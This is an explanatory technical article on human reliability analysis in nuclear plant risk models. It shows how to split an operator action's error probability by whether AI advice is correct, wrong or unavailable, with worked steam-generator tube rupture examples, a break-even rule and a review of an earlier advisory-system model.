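# Splitting Operator Actions by the Quality of AI Advice in Plant Risk Models

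## What is an operator action in a plant risk model, and where does AI advice enter?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment, estimates how often a complex plant would suffer each of its possible accidents. Analysts use it mainly for nuclear power stations, and use related forms for chemical and other process plants. A PRA lists sequences of events that each start with a disturbance and end in safe shutdown or damage, and it gives each sequence a frequency, usually per year of operating one reactor.

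These sequences include operators' actions as well as pumps and valves. Many accidents stay harmless only if operators take a particular action in time, so the model must include the probability that they fail. That probability depends on the operators' circumstances, which AI advice can improve or worsen. An analyst can account for this by dividing the action into three cases, in which the advice is correct, wrong or unavailable, and giving each case its own probability of human error. A single accident can illustrate the ordinary treatment of operator actions, which this split modifies.

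### A broken tube and its event tree

In a pressurized water reactor, hot and slightly radioactive water circulates under high pressure through thousands of thin tubes inside a steam generator. Separate water outside the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. When a tube breaks, reactor water pours into the steam side, and from there radioactive material can reach the open air through steam valves, bypassing the containment building that encloses the reactor.

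Steam generator tube ruptures are rare. Koszela and Sokołowski (2015) count at least 14 reported worldwide since 1975, each involving a single tube, and note that the leak can exceed what the normal make-up pumps replace. In *Steam Generator Tube Failures* (1996), MacDonald, Shah and colleagues found about one spontaneous rupture every two years and wrote that operators did not always find the plant's response easy to control. Ruptures made up only a small part of the core damage frequency that PRAs calculated, but they mattered because the radioactive material was likely to escape past the containment.

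An event tree is a diagram of how such an accident can unfold. It starts from an initiating event, here the broken tube, and branches at each later point where something can succeed or fail. In a small tree, the first branch is whether automatic systems shut down the reactor and start emergency pumps that replace the lost water. The second is whether the operators isolate the damaged generator. They have to recognize the rupture, work out which generator has it (usually from radiation alarms and a rising water level), and close the valves that let steam out of that generator and feedwater into it. They then cool the reactor with the other generators and lower its pressure until the leak stops.

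Suppose a reactor has tube ruptures at a frequency of 0.002 per year, the automatic systems fail once in 1,000 ruptures, and the operators fail to isolate the generator in time once in 100. These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, not data from a particular plant.

| Automatic systems | Operators isolate the generator | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | In time | Leak stops, reactor cools down | 0.002 × 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.00198 |
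| Work | Too late or never | Leak continues, with a possible release past the containment | 0.002 × 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002 |
| Fail | Not worked out here | Reactor loses water without automatic replacement | 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002 |

The operators' failure sits in the middle row, whose frequency is a product of three terms:

f(sequence) = f(rupture) × P(automatic systems work | rupture) × P(operators fail | rupture, automatic systems work)

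The result is about once in 50,000 years of operation. The vertical bar means "given that" and marks a conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing when another has already happened. Every branch of an event tree has a conditional probability. Operators whose emergency pumps are running have more time than operators whose pumps have failed, so an analyst may well give the same action a different chance of failure in each case. In a full PRA the tree would also continue from the middle row, because a crew that has missed the time limit can still cool the plant down before the emergency water runs out.

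### The human failure event and its probability

Analysts call the operators' failure in the middle row a human failure event, which is a basic event in the PRA that represents operators not doing what the sequence requires. A usable definition states the action and the limit, for instance "the crew fails to identify and isolate the damaged generator before it fills with water". The event's probability is the human error probability (HEP), which is 0.01 in the example. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that identifies such events and estimates their probabilities.

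HRA methods generally begin by dividing the action into parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, and its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) divides an action into five functions. In a tube rupture, the crew must notice the radiation alarm (detection), realize that a tube has broken and in which generator (understanding), decide to isolate that generator (decisionmaking) and close the right valves (action execution). If several teams are involved, they must also coordinate (interteam coordination). Failure in any of these functions can cause the human failure event. The failure can be an omission or an error of commission, which is a wrong action taken, such as isolating a healthy generator by mistake while the damaged one goes on leaking.

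The HEP also depends on the context in which the crew works. Analysts describe this context through performance shaping factors, such as time pressure, training and display quality, which make failure more or less likely. The NRC method uses 20 of these, called performance-influencing factors, in four groups covering the environment, the plant's systems, the personnel and the task.

The HEP for an action depends heavily on context. If a steam line breaks at the same time as the tube and the radiation indications on the steam side fail, the crew loses its clearest clue while other alarms distract it. The required action is the same, but an analyst would give it a higher HEP. If the HEP is 0.05 instead of 0.01, the frequency in the middle row rises from about 0.00002 to 0.0001 per year. A sequence's frequency is proportional to the HEP, so a fivefold error in the HEP causes a fivefold error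 in the frequency.

A human error probability (HEP) is an estimate for a defined action in a defined context, and it depends heavily on how the context is defined. Analysts can choose from many human reliability analysis (HRA) methods, and the differences between them prompted a large test, which NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarizes. Organizations from ten countries took part. The study compared the methods' predictions with the performance of real crews, who worked through simulated accidents, including tube ruptures, in a full-scope research simulator at Halden in Norway.

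### What an advisor does in the control loop

Andreas Bye, a chief scientist at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology who works on the Halden programme, describes where AI could enter plant operation in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026). He starts from the control loop, which he defines as all the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. Human operators are part of this loop.

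The innermost layer is process automation, such as a controller that keeps the water in a tank at a set level. Bye mentions a learning system that took over this job at a chemical plant where a conventional controller could not be used. He thinks a nuclear plant might accept something similar if engineers confine the system to a few known inputs and outputs, test it for that use, and keep independent safety systems as backup. The layer around the automation is a safety loop, which shuts the plant down in an emergency. Designers have traditionally protected this loop with diverse equipment and analog backups, and Bye does not consider it ready for AI-based methods.

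The control room crew handles every step from detection to action, and an AI system can advise them. It recommends a diagnosis or an action, and the operators decide and act themselves. In Bye's examples, one system filters alarms, which tend to arrive in floods during a disturbance. Another helps diagnose the state of the plant, and a third supports the use of procedures. In the tube rupture, the filter would bring the radiation alarm to the top of the list, the diagnostic aid would identify the damaged generator, and the procedure aid would propose the step that isolates it. The crew would still close the valves, so these aids mainly affect detection, understanding and decisionmaking.

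Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a diagnostic advisor from Argonne National Laboratory. A program called PRO-AID diagnoses faults using plant data and physics-based models. A second component puts the reasoning into a structured form that limits what a language model can produce, and the language model then explains the fault to the operators in plain words. This design should reduce invented explanations, but a failed instrument could still cause a wrong diagnosis.

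Some AI systems go beyond giving advice and act themselves. Bye's diagram of the loop includes AI that bypasses the control room, though operators may be able to interrupt it. In a small-scale example in July 2026, a team let a learning model adjust the power of a low-power research reactor at Purdue University. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026).

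The boundary between advice and control is not always sharp. *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026) describes computerized support systems that leave final judgment and control authority to the operator. It also describes an assistant designed to check what an operator is about to do and intervene if the action looks inappropriate. In a PRA, an analyst can treat a system that moves valves by itself much like other equipment, with its own failure probability. But an advisor's mistake affects the plant only through what the operators do, so it has to enter the model through the human failure event.

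Bye writes that AI engineers may regard correct answers 94% of the time as a good result, whereas nuclear process control requires failure rates "in the area of 10E-6", or roughly one in a million. Taken at face value, the two failure rates differ by a factor of about 60,000. The comparison is loose because Bye does not give a unit for the nuclear rate, and the 94% does not describe a particular control-room system. Bye also allows that AI that is not itself safe might be used safely, provided the safety claim rests on conventional systems running in parallel.

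An analyst who lowers an HEP because the crew has an advisor cannot rely on the lower value, because part of the safety claim now rests on the advice. In the tube rupture example, the crew alone fails once in 100 times, and it would fail more often if it blindly followed an advisor with a 6% error rate. Whether such an advisor helps depends on how often the operators catch its mistakes. Bye raises the same doubt when he asks whether operators will trust the system even when it fails, or distrust it when it is right.

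### Control rooms in late 2026

By late 2026, most US nuclear plants had adopted AI, mainly to help with paperwork. Nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI tools that year and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The best-known product, Atomic Canyon's Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, helps staff search very large document collections, as Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported. Searching documents is a different task from advising a crew during an accident. But Bye points out that a plant could connect such a system to the control room and use it for live advice, and that it would then deserve the same scrutiny as any other advisor to the crew.

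Work on live advice was at an earlier stage. On a page updated on 5 November 2026, the NRC described AI as "increasingly being explored" across the nuclear sector. The NRC uses the term "super intelligence" for AI on that page, having adopted it after an executive order in September. In 2024, it had concluded that its existing rules could generally accommodate the technology, though some areas needed clearer guidance.

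Regulators, plant owners and technologists from several countries worked through a mock safety case for AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reported that they saw considerable value in it, but that technical justification remained a challenge. The language-model agent that Park and colleagues built operated only in a simulator, where a checking layer accepted or rejected each action it proposed. They aimed to produce a traceable record of its choices, not to measure its performance. A PRA analyst in late 2026 therefore had little or no operating experience of accident advisors to draw on.

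### One action, three contexts

An ordinary human error probability (HEP) applies to one context. For the tube rupture, the analyst writes down the alarms, displays, procedures and available time, and estimates a single probability that a crew will fail in those conditions.

With an AI advisor in the control room, the same rupture can put the crew in different situations. If the advisor identifies the right generator, the crew may isolate it sooner. If it recommends isolating a healthy one, the crew must find reasons to reject plausible advice while the leak continues. If the advisor is out of service, the crew must work from alarms and procedures alone, possibly after years of working with it.

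Human factors research gives reasons to expect different error rates in these positions. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), psychologists at the NRC, warn in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that operators can err by trusting automation too much or too little. They add that skills become hard to retain when operators seldom perform a critical action by hand. They discuss automation in advanced reactors generally, so their warning suggests a direction for the effect but not its size.

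Bye expects HRA methods that start from the human to remain usable with AI, but an analyst who applies one still has to specify which of these positions the crew is in. Each position has its own conditional HEP, the probability that the operators fail given that the advice is correct, wrong or unavailable. A single HEP for the whole action is an average of the three, weighted by how often each occurs in that particular accident, so its accuracy is limited by how well the analyst knows those frequencies.

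## How does splitting by correct, wrong and unavailable advice work?

The three conditional HEPs combine through the law of total probability, a basic rule that computes the chance of an event from its chances in separate cases. The cases must cover every possibility and must not overlap. For the three states of the advice, the rule gives:

total HEP = p(correct) × H(correct) + p(wrong) × H(wrong) + p(unavailable) × H(unavailable)

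Each p is a branch probability, the chance of that advice state once the accident has reached the point where the crew must act. Each H is the conditional HEP in that state. The three branch probabilities add up to 1.

In the event tree for the tube rupture, the split adds a branching point between the automatic systems and the operators. After the tube breaks and the emergency pumps start, the tree divides into branches for correct, wrong and unavailable advice. Each of these divides again according to whether the crew isolates the damaged generator in time, so three of the six paths end in the human failure event. The analyst can add the probabilities of those three paths and use the total in place of the old HEP, or keep the paths separate if they leave the crew in different positions. For example, a crew that closed off a healthy generator on wrong advice, unlike one that was only slow,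 has to reverse that step before it can recover.

The formula does not assume that the advisor and the crew fail independently, but the analyst must estimate all six numbers for the same accident. An advisor's accuracy over a mixed set of test cases may therefore differ from its p(correct) in a tube rupture. Bye notes that engineers can, to a certain extent, validate that machine-learning software gives the same output for the same input. For an advisor that does, p(wrong) is the share of tube ruptures whose details lead it to a wrong answer. A language model may also give different answers to the same situation, which adds a second source of chance.

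### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the advisor is correct in 97% of tube ruptures, wrong in 1% and unavailable in 2%. The crew fails to isolate the generator 0.5% of the time with correct advice, 50% with wrong advice and 1% with no advice, which is the same rate as for a crew that never had an advisor. These values are illustrative.

| State of the advice | Branch probability | Conditional HEP | Contribution to total | Share of total |
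|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.00485 | 48% |
| Wrong | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00500 | 50% |
| Unavailable | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00020 | 2% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.01005 | 100% |

The crew's total failure rate is 0.01005, compared with 0.01 with no advisor. Correct advice halves the failure rate and arrives 97% of the time, but the plant is no safer because wrong advice, which arrives 1% of the time, accounts for about half the total.

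In 10,000 imagined ruptures, crews without an advisor would fail 100 times. With the advisor, 9,700 crews receive correct advice and fail about 48 times instead of 97. Another 100 crews receive wrong advice and fail 50 times instead of once. The remaining 200 receive no advice and fail twice, as they would have anyway. The advisor prevents about 49 failures but causes about 49 others, so the total stays at about 100.

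### The break-even rule

Let H0 be the HEP of a crew that never had an advisor. The advisor helps if the total HEP is below H0. Because the branch probabilities add up to 1, H0 equals p(correct) × H0 + p(wrong) × H0 + p(unavailable) × H0. Comparing this with the total HEP term by term gives the condition:

p(correct) × [H0 − H(correct)] > p(wrong) × [H(wrong) − H0] + p(unavailable) × [H(unavailable) − H0]

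The left side is the failure probability that correct advice removes, and the right side is what wrong advice and outages add. If losing the advisor leaves the crew as good as one that never had it, H(unavailable) equals H0 and the last term is zero. As long as correct advice lowers the HEP and wrong advice raises it, the condition then becomes:

p(wrong) / p(correct) < [H0 − H(correct)] / [H(wrong) − H0]

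With the illustrative HEPs, the right side is 0.005 / 0.49, or about 0.0102, so the advisor must be correct at least 98 times for each time it is wrong. In the example, the ratio of wrong to correct advice is 0.01 / 0.97, or about 0.0103, which is slightly above the limit.

The limit is strict because the unaided crew has a failure probability of only 0.01. Correct advice can lower that probability by at most 0.01, while wrong advice can raise it by up to 0.99. Even if the crew never failed when given correct advice, the limit would rise only to about 0.0204, or one wrong recommendation for every 49 correct ones.

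The limit also depends on the action's difficulty. Suppose correct advice halves the crew's HEP and wrong advice raises it to 0.5. For an action that unaided crews fail once in 1,000 times, the advisor can be wrong only about once for every 1,000 times it is correct. For an action they fail once in ten times, it can be wrong once for every eight times it is correct. Advice can therefore help most on difficult actions, unless the advisor is also wrong more often in those situations.

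Bye mentions a 94% rate of correct answers. Suppose an advisor achieved that rate in tube ruptures, was wrong in the other 6% and was never unavailable. With the same H0 and H(correct), it would help only if H(wrong) were below about 0.088. Crews would therefore have to perform the action successfully at least 91% of the time when the advice was wrong.

### Which input matters most

Halving or doubling each input in turn shows how strongly the total depends on it. When p(wrong) or p(unavailable) changes, p(correct) is adjusted so that the three probabilities still sum to 1.

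| Input and starting value | Total HEP if halved | Total HEP if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| H(correct), 0.005 | 0.00763 | 0.01490 |
| H(wrong), 0.5 | 0.00755 | 0.01505 |
| H(unavailable), 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.01025 |
| p(wrong), 0.01 | 0.00758 | 0.01500 |
| p(unavailable), 0.02 | 0.01000 | 0.01015 |

The total is about equally sensitive to H(correct), H(wrong) and p(wrong), and barely sensitive to the two inputs for unavailable advice, but an analyst will be less sure of some inputs than others. If correct advice does no harm, H(correct) lies between zero and H0, which keeps the total between 0.0052 and 0.0149. H(wrong) cannot exceed 1, so the total stays below 0.0151 even if every misled crew fails. The probability of wrong advice could raise the total much further. If it could be ten times lower or higher than the assumed 0.01, the total ranges from 0.0056 to 0.0546. For a new advisor with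 little operating history, p(wrong) is therefore likely to be the most important input to estimate accurately.

Wrong advice also raises the total HEP far more than missing advice does. Moving one percentage point of cases from correct to wrong raises the total by 0.00495, while moving it from correct to unavailable raises it by 0.00005. An advisor could therefore lower the total by withholding its recommendation when its confidence is low. Suppose it gives correct advice in 89.8% of ruptures, wrong advice in 0.2% and none in 10%. It helps the crew less often than the original advisor, but the total HEP falls to about 0.0065, roughly a third below that of the unaided crew.

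### What makes advice correct

These results depend on where the analyst draws the lines between the three states, which depends on how the analyst defined the human failure event. Michael Hildebrandt gives an example in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (2026). The advice "tube rupture" alone could be correct when the event is failure to diagnose a tube rupture and enter the appropriate response path, but it is incomplete when the event is failure to isolate the damaged generator, because it does not identify the generator.

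Once the failure event is defined, advice counts as correct if a crew that followed it promptly would avoid the failure, given the plant's actual state. It counts as wrong if following it would lead the crew away from success.

The true plant state can differ from what the instruments show. Jafarli and Al-Douri's *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* analyzes the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. One of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air gave a false reading of 74.5 degrees, while the other never exceeded 15.3. The flight software relied on the faulty sensor alone and pushed the nose down. That software acted by itself rather than advising the pilots, but an advisor that relied on a failed radiation monitor could go wrong in the same way. The analyst would count its recommendation as wrong even if it followed soundly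 from the data.

An advisor can also recommend the right action for a bad reason, such as when a language model correctly identifies the damaged generator but cites an alarm that never sounded. Hildebrandt's *Nuclear AI Wiki* (2026) is an online knowledge base that draws on six of his reports about AI agents in nuclear plants. Its *Human Reliability Analysis* page lists three new human failure events: following incorrect AI, overriding correct AI, and failing to detect a hallucination (fabricated information that the AI presents as fact). In the three-way split, a fabricated alarm does not make the advice wrong if the recommended action still succeeds. If the fabrication makes the recommendation wrong, accepting it is the same failure as following incorrect advice, and an analyst who added both events to the PRA would count that failure twice.

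Jafarli and Al-Douri leave defining AI failure modes and estimating their probabilities to future work. For now, an analyst has to settle the borderline cases separately for each advisor.

### Late, partial and hedged advice

Advice that arrives too late for the crew to use counts as unavailable. Advice can also arrive in time but be based on a situation that has since changed. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, explains that a language-model agent works from a snapshot of the situation. New alarms and operator decisions may come in while it is composing its answer, so an answer that is well reasoned for the snapshot can be unsafe by the time the crew reads it. If the advisor recommends cooling the reactor with a generator that has since failed, the advice is wrong, even though it would have been correct a few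 minutes earlier.

How to classify partly correct advice depends on what the error would do. If the advisor recognizes a tube rupture but picks the wrong generator, the advice is wrong. The advice is also wrong if the advisor picks the right generator but omits a valve that, left open, would let the leak continue. An advisor that recognizes the rupture but does not name a generator gives the crew true and useful information but leaves part of the diagnosis to them. None of the three states describes that case well. If it is likely to be common, the analyst can give it a fourth branch with its own probability and HEP, which adds a term to the formula.

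Hedged advice raises a similar problem. Bye asks whether operators should use a language model to explore possible causes of a failure or to obtain a final diagnosis. An advisor built for exploration might give a 70% probability of a tube rupture and 30% of a steam line break. The analyst could treat the more likely cause as the advice, but a crew will probably question a hedged diagnosis more readily than a confident one, so H(wrong) should differ between the two. A system with several AI agents can also give the crew conflicting recommendations, which Hildebrandt lists among the failures of such systems. If one recommendation is correct and another is wrong, the analyst needs either a rule for choosing which one to classify or a separate branch for disagreement.

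The choice of label does not affect the total HEP if the analyst adjusts both the probability of each label and the HEP given that label. Suppose late advice arrives in 1% of ruptures and crews that receive it fail 3 times in 100. It then contributes 0.0003 to the total under any of the three labels. But if the analyst files it under correct advice and keeps an H(correct) of 0.005 from an experiment in which all the advice was prompt, the contribution falls to 0.00005 and the model omits most of the harm from late advice.

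### Announced outages, silent outages and false alarms

Crews can experience unavailable advice in different ways. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Degradation and Recovery* describes an explicit failure as one in which an AI agent reports an error or stops with a detectable signal. In a silent failure, the agent stops producing output without any signal, and operators cannot tell whether it has crashed or has nothing to report. An agent can also degrade and keep producing output of declining quality, which the wiki describes as the hardest failure to detect. In the three-way split, a degraded agent is still available, so its recommendations count as correct or wrong, and degradation mainly raises p(wrong).

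The crew knows it must work from alarms and procedures alone after an announced outage, but after a silent one it may wait for advice that never comes or assume that the advisor has found nothing wrong. Hildebrandt warns that an agent that is slow or has timed out may still appear to be an available team member, and that the rest of the team may then treat its silence as agreement.

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), Adam Stein, who works on nuclear energy at the Breakthrough Institute, describes a similar mistake that people who review safety documents can make. They fail to act because the system didn't prompt them, and they treat the lack of a prompt as evidence. The effect may be weaker for control room crews, because they have alarms and procedures that reviewers lack.

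Silence is most misleading if the advisor is designed to display an alert automatically whenever it recognizes a rupture. The crew then has reason to read a blank screen as "no rupture", but the screen is also blank if the advisor has crashed or is running and has missed the rupture. An analyst can count both cases as wrong advice, or can divide the unavailable state into announced and silent outages. In the illustrative example, suppose a quarter of the outages are silent and crews fail 10% of the time during those. Outages then contribute 0.00065 to the total instead of 0.0002, raising it to 0.0105.

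Designers can turn some silent outages into announced ones. Hildebrandt proposes showing each agent's status, its delay and the time of its latest data, and having an agent send a message when it has nothing to add. The crew could then tell a working advisor from one that has failed, although the message would not reveal that a working advisor had missed the rupture.

A false alarm is a report of a rupture that has not happened. It cannot occur in the tube rupture sequence, which begins with a real rupture. If a crew responds by isolating a healthy generator during normal operation, it commits an error of commission that could start a different accident. The analyst has to count that error elsewhere in the PRA. An advisor that reports ruptures more readily will miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms, so an analyst who examines only the rupture sequence may overrate it.

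False alarms can still affect that sequence indirectly. During a real rupture, the advisor might also report a pump failure that has not occurred. If this false report draws the crew away from the damaged generator, the analyst can treat it as wrong advice. If it only distracts them while the correct recommendation stays on the screen, the distraction raises H(correct). A history of false alarms could also raise H(correct) if crews learn to ignore the advisor.

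### Why losing the advisor can be worse than never having it

The simple break-even rule assumes that H(unavailable) equals H0. This is reasonable soon after a plant installs an advisor, when its operators still have long experience of working without one. The assumption becomes less reliable as crews come to rely on the tool and their unaided skills fade. A crew that loses its advisor may then do worse than a crew that never had one.

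Loss of skill is only one possible reason. In the middle of an accident, the crew may use part of its limited time finding out that the advisor has failed, and then has to switch to another way of working. The plant may also have reduced its staff or simplified its displays because the advisor took over some of the work. In NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), O'Hara and colleagues note that digital systems are generally reliable but could affect operators' performance if they degrade or fail. They developed guidance for reviewing how well a control room helps its staff detect and manage such conditions.

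Nuclear AI Wiki holds that operators must be able to perform every credited action (an action on which the plant's safety case relies) without AI. Even when a crew meets this requirement, H(unavailable) can be higher than H0. A crew that isolates the generator 95 times out of 100 when the advisor is unavailable can perform the action, but it fails five times as often as the unaided crew in the example.

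Under the full break-even condition, if the advisor is unavailable in 2% of ruptures and H(unavailable) equals H0, the advisor helps as long as p(wrong) is below about 0.0099. If H(unavailable) is 0.1, the limit falls to about 0.0063. The effect is larger for the advisor that withholds its recommendation in 10% of ruptures. Withholding doubtful advice works only if crews stay good at managing without it. This advisor's total HEP was about 0.0065 when a crew without advice failed once in 100 times. If that crew fails 5 times in 100, the total is about 0.0105, and the plant would be slightly better off without the advisor.

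Bye suggests keeping operators active by having a language model give them good and bad advice in random order, which he calls a wild idea. In the formula, this might lower both H(wrong) and H(unavailable), but it would raise p(wrong) whenever the bad advice came during a real accident. Confining the exercise to a training simulator would avoid that increase.

The baseline H0 can be hard to find. An existing plant usually has an HRA for crews without an advisor, which can supply H0. A new plant designed around an advisor has no such crews, so the analyst would have to imagine a control room without the tool and estimate an HEP for it, perhaps starting from a general value. According to Nuclear AI Wiki's *SPAR-H*, this HRA method starts from 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for carrying out a known procedure, and multiplies these values by factors for the context. The diagnosis value happens to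 match the H0 in the example, but it describes diagnosis in general rather than this particular one.

### The four-path version

An analyst can split the crew's response as well as the advice. Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration* describes a tree that branches on whether the AI's recommendation is correct and on whether the operator follows or overrides it.

| AI recommendation | Operator | Outcome in the wiki |
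|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows | Success |
| Correct | Overrides | Potential error, from too little trust |
| Incorrect | Follows | Potential error, from automation bias |
| Incorrect | Overrides | Success, through independent judgment |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The tree comes from the fifth of Hildebrandt's six reports, which covers HRA. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 5* (2026), a summary of that report, calls for the same two branching points.

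The four-path tree shows more directly than the three-way split how wrong advice leads to failure. If crews always failed when they overrode correct advice or followed incorrect advice, and always succeeded on the other two paths, H(correct) would equal the rate of overriding correct advice and H(wrong) would equal the rate of following incorrect advice. But crews can also follow correct advice and close the valves too late, or reject incorrect advice and then make a different mistake. The conditional HEPs in the three-way split include these failures because they cover everything the crew does after receiving the advice.

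The tree has no path for unavailable advice, which a crew can neither follow nor override. This omission barely matters in the illustrative example, where the total is still about 0.01005 if the analyst ignores outages and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1. But if H(unavailable) is 0.1, the three-way total is 0.01185, and the tree without outages understates it by about 15%. Counting outages as incorrect advice would cause a larger error in the other direction, raising the total to 0.01985. Adding a fifth path for a crew that works unaided solves the problem, and the wiki's page on degradation already describes such a mode, called "No-AI operation".

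The wiki also reports a preliminary analysis in which the AI's reliability and the operators' automation bias account for most of the uncertainty. These correspond roughly to p(wrong) and H(wrong). In the illustrative example, H(correct) affects the total just as strongly, because if correct advice doesn't help the crew, nothing offsets the harm from wrong advice.

The wiki recommends a screening test because data are lacking. The analyst assumes pessimistic values for the AI's reliability and for automation bias, then checks whether the advisor still gives a net benefit. Suppose p(wrong) is 0.05 and H(wrong) is 0.9, with p(unavailable) still 0.02 and the other HEPs unchanged. The total HEP is then about 0.05, five times that of the unaided crew, so the advisor fails. Passing would be fairly strong evidence that an advisor helps, provided the analyst also chose cautious values for H(correct)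 and H(unavailable). A failure is harder to interpret. According to the summary of Hildebrandt's fifth report, no empirical data from evaluations of AI in the nuclear domain existed as of April 2026, so an advisor may fail only because the assumed values are far worse than the real ones.

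## How can the model represent an operator who may follow or reject the advice?

Neither H(wrong) nor the four-path tree in Nuclear AI Wiki accounts for what the operators thought before the advice arrived. Wrong advice can only hurt an operator who has already found the damaged generator, while correct advice can help one who has mistakenly picked a healthy generator.

Lee, Kim and Seong (2008), in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, included this first judgement in an early nuclear calculation to estimate how much a set of computer aids would reduce operators' failures in an advanced control room. One of the aids was a fault diagnosis system, which reads plant data and lists possible faults with their expected causes. Engineers had already developed such systems with neural networks and other techniques.

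### The formula and its six paths

In the model, the operator assesses the situation, and the diagnosis system either agrees or disagrees. The operator's own assessment is correct with probability b_c and wrong with probability b_w. The diagnosis system is correct with probability f_c and wrong with probability f_w. Each pair adds up to 1.

Two more numbers describe what happens when the operator and the system disagree. An operator who was right keeps to that assessment against wrong advice with probability q. An operator who was wrong accepts the correction from right advice with probability r. The formula is then:

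P(correct assessment) = b_c × (f_c + f_w × q) + b_w × f_c × r

The table shows each path for a skilled operator with b_c = 0.99249, a diagnosis system that is correct 99% of the time, and q and r both equal to 0.5. Lee and colleagues used these values.

| Operator's first assessment | Diagnosis system | Operator's response | Probability | Final assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | No conflict | b_c × f_c = 0.98257 | Correct |
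| Correct | Wrong | Keeps to own view | b_c × f_w × q = 0.00496 | Correct |
| Correct | Wrong | Gives in | b_c × f_w × (1 − q) = 0.00496 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Correct | Accepts correction | b_w × f_c × r = 0.00372 | Correct |
| Wrong | Correct | Keeps to own view | b_w × f_c × (1 − r) = 0.00372 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing prompts a correction | b_w × f_w = 0.00008 | Wrong |

In 10,000 accidents, this operator alone would misjudge about 75. The system corrects 37 of those, but its advice leads the operator to abandon a correct assessment in 50 others, so the total rises to about 88.

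The last row is a simplification because the operator and the system could be wrong in different ways. For instance, one might suspect a steam line break and the other a loss of coolant inside the containment. That disagreement might lead the operator to look again, but the model does not account for this.

The formula can be used within the three-way split. With correct advice, the operator fails only if their initial assessment is wrong and they reject the advice, so H(correct) = b_w × (1 − r). With wrong advice, the operator succeeds only if their initial assessment is right and they keep to it, so H(wrong) = 1 − b_c × q. For the skilled operator, these are about 0.0038 and 0.504, close to the illustrative 0.005 and 0.5 used earlier. These probabilities cover only the assessment, and the operator can still make a mistake when carrying out the procedure.

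### The accident and the assumed values

Lee and colleagues applied the formula to a steam generator tube rupture in a Westinghouse-type reactor, combined with a common-cause failure of the sensors that measure pressure in the reactor's water system. They ran the accident on a compact simulator and found that neither reactor shutdown nor emergency water injection started automatically. The operator therefore had to recognize the rupture, shut down ("trip") the reactor by hand and start the injection. The researchers calculated failure probabilities for two tasks, tripping the reactor and isolating the damaged generator.

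A Bayesian belief network represents the operator's thinking. This is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables feeding into it. The network has four possible plant states (normal operation, loss of coolant, tube rupture and steam line break) and 15 indicators that can each rise, fall or stay the same. The operator starts with a strong expectation of normal operation and updates the probability of each state from the indicators. For a skilled operator without aids, the network gave a probability of 99.2% for tube rupture, 0.5% for normal operation and small remainders for the other two states.

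The model uses that 99.2% as b_c, the chance of assessing the situation correctly. This is debatable, because an operator who is 99.2% sure of a rupture would presumably treat it as one every time, not 99.2% of the time.

The error rates for reading indicators, skipping procedure steps and choosing the wrong switch came from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook of human error probabilities. No such source existed for q and r. Lee and colleagues argued that operators could use their knowledge and experience to recognize an inappropriate diagnosis, since the system showed the expected causes. They assumed that skilled operators would do so 50% of the time and novices 30%, and used the same percentages for r. Because such diagnosis systems were still under development, they assumed three levels of reliability, 99.9%, 99% and 95%.

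The three other aids were digital indicators, a computerized procedure system that lets operators check off completed steps, and an operation validation system that warns of inappropriate actions. The formula for the validation system includes a third recovery probability, s, the chance that an operator heeds a justified warning. It is set at 70% for skilled operators and 50% for novices. The formula has no term for an unjustified warning that stops a correct action, so the system can only help in the model.

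### The published results

Lee and colleagues compared seven combinations, from analogue indicators with no aid to all four aids together. The table gives the failure probabilities for the two extremes.

| Task and operator | No aid | All aids, 99.9% reliable | All aids, 99% | All aids, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip, skilled | 0.0174 | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 0.0195 |
| Reactor trip, novice | 0.0233 | 0.0070 | 0.0133 | 0.0272 |
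| Isolation, skilled | 0.0228 | 0.0067 | 0.0112 | 0.0212 |
| Isolation, novice | 0.0290 | 0.0104 | 0.0166 | 0.0306 |

At 99.9% reliability, the aids cut a skilled operator's chance of failing to trip the reactor by 71%. At 95%, they made failure more likely for both novices and skilled operators. In the isolation task, novices still did worse with 95% reliable aids than with no aid, but skilled operators did slightly better.

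These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the diagnosis system because none of the seven combinations has both digital indicators and check-off lists without it. Digital indicators reduce reading errors to a third of the analogue rate, and check-off lists reduce skipped steps, whether or not the diagnosis is correct. A hand calculation from the paper's inputs gives a failure probability of about 0.0075 for a skilled operator performing the reactor trip with only those two aids. Adding a diagnosis system that is 99% reliable raises it to 0.0103, which is still lower than with no aids.

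### When the advice helps

Comparing the sum of the three failing paths with b_w, the operator's error rate without the system, gives the condition for the system to help:

b_c × f_w × (1 − q) < b_w × f_c × r

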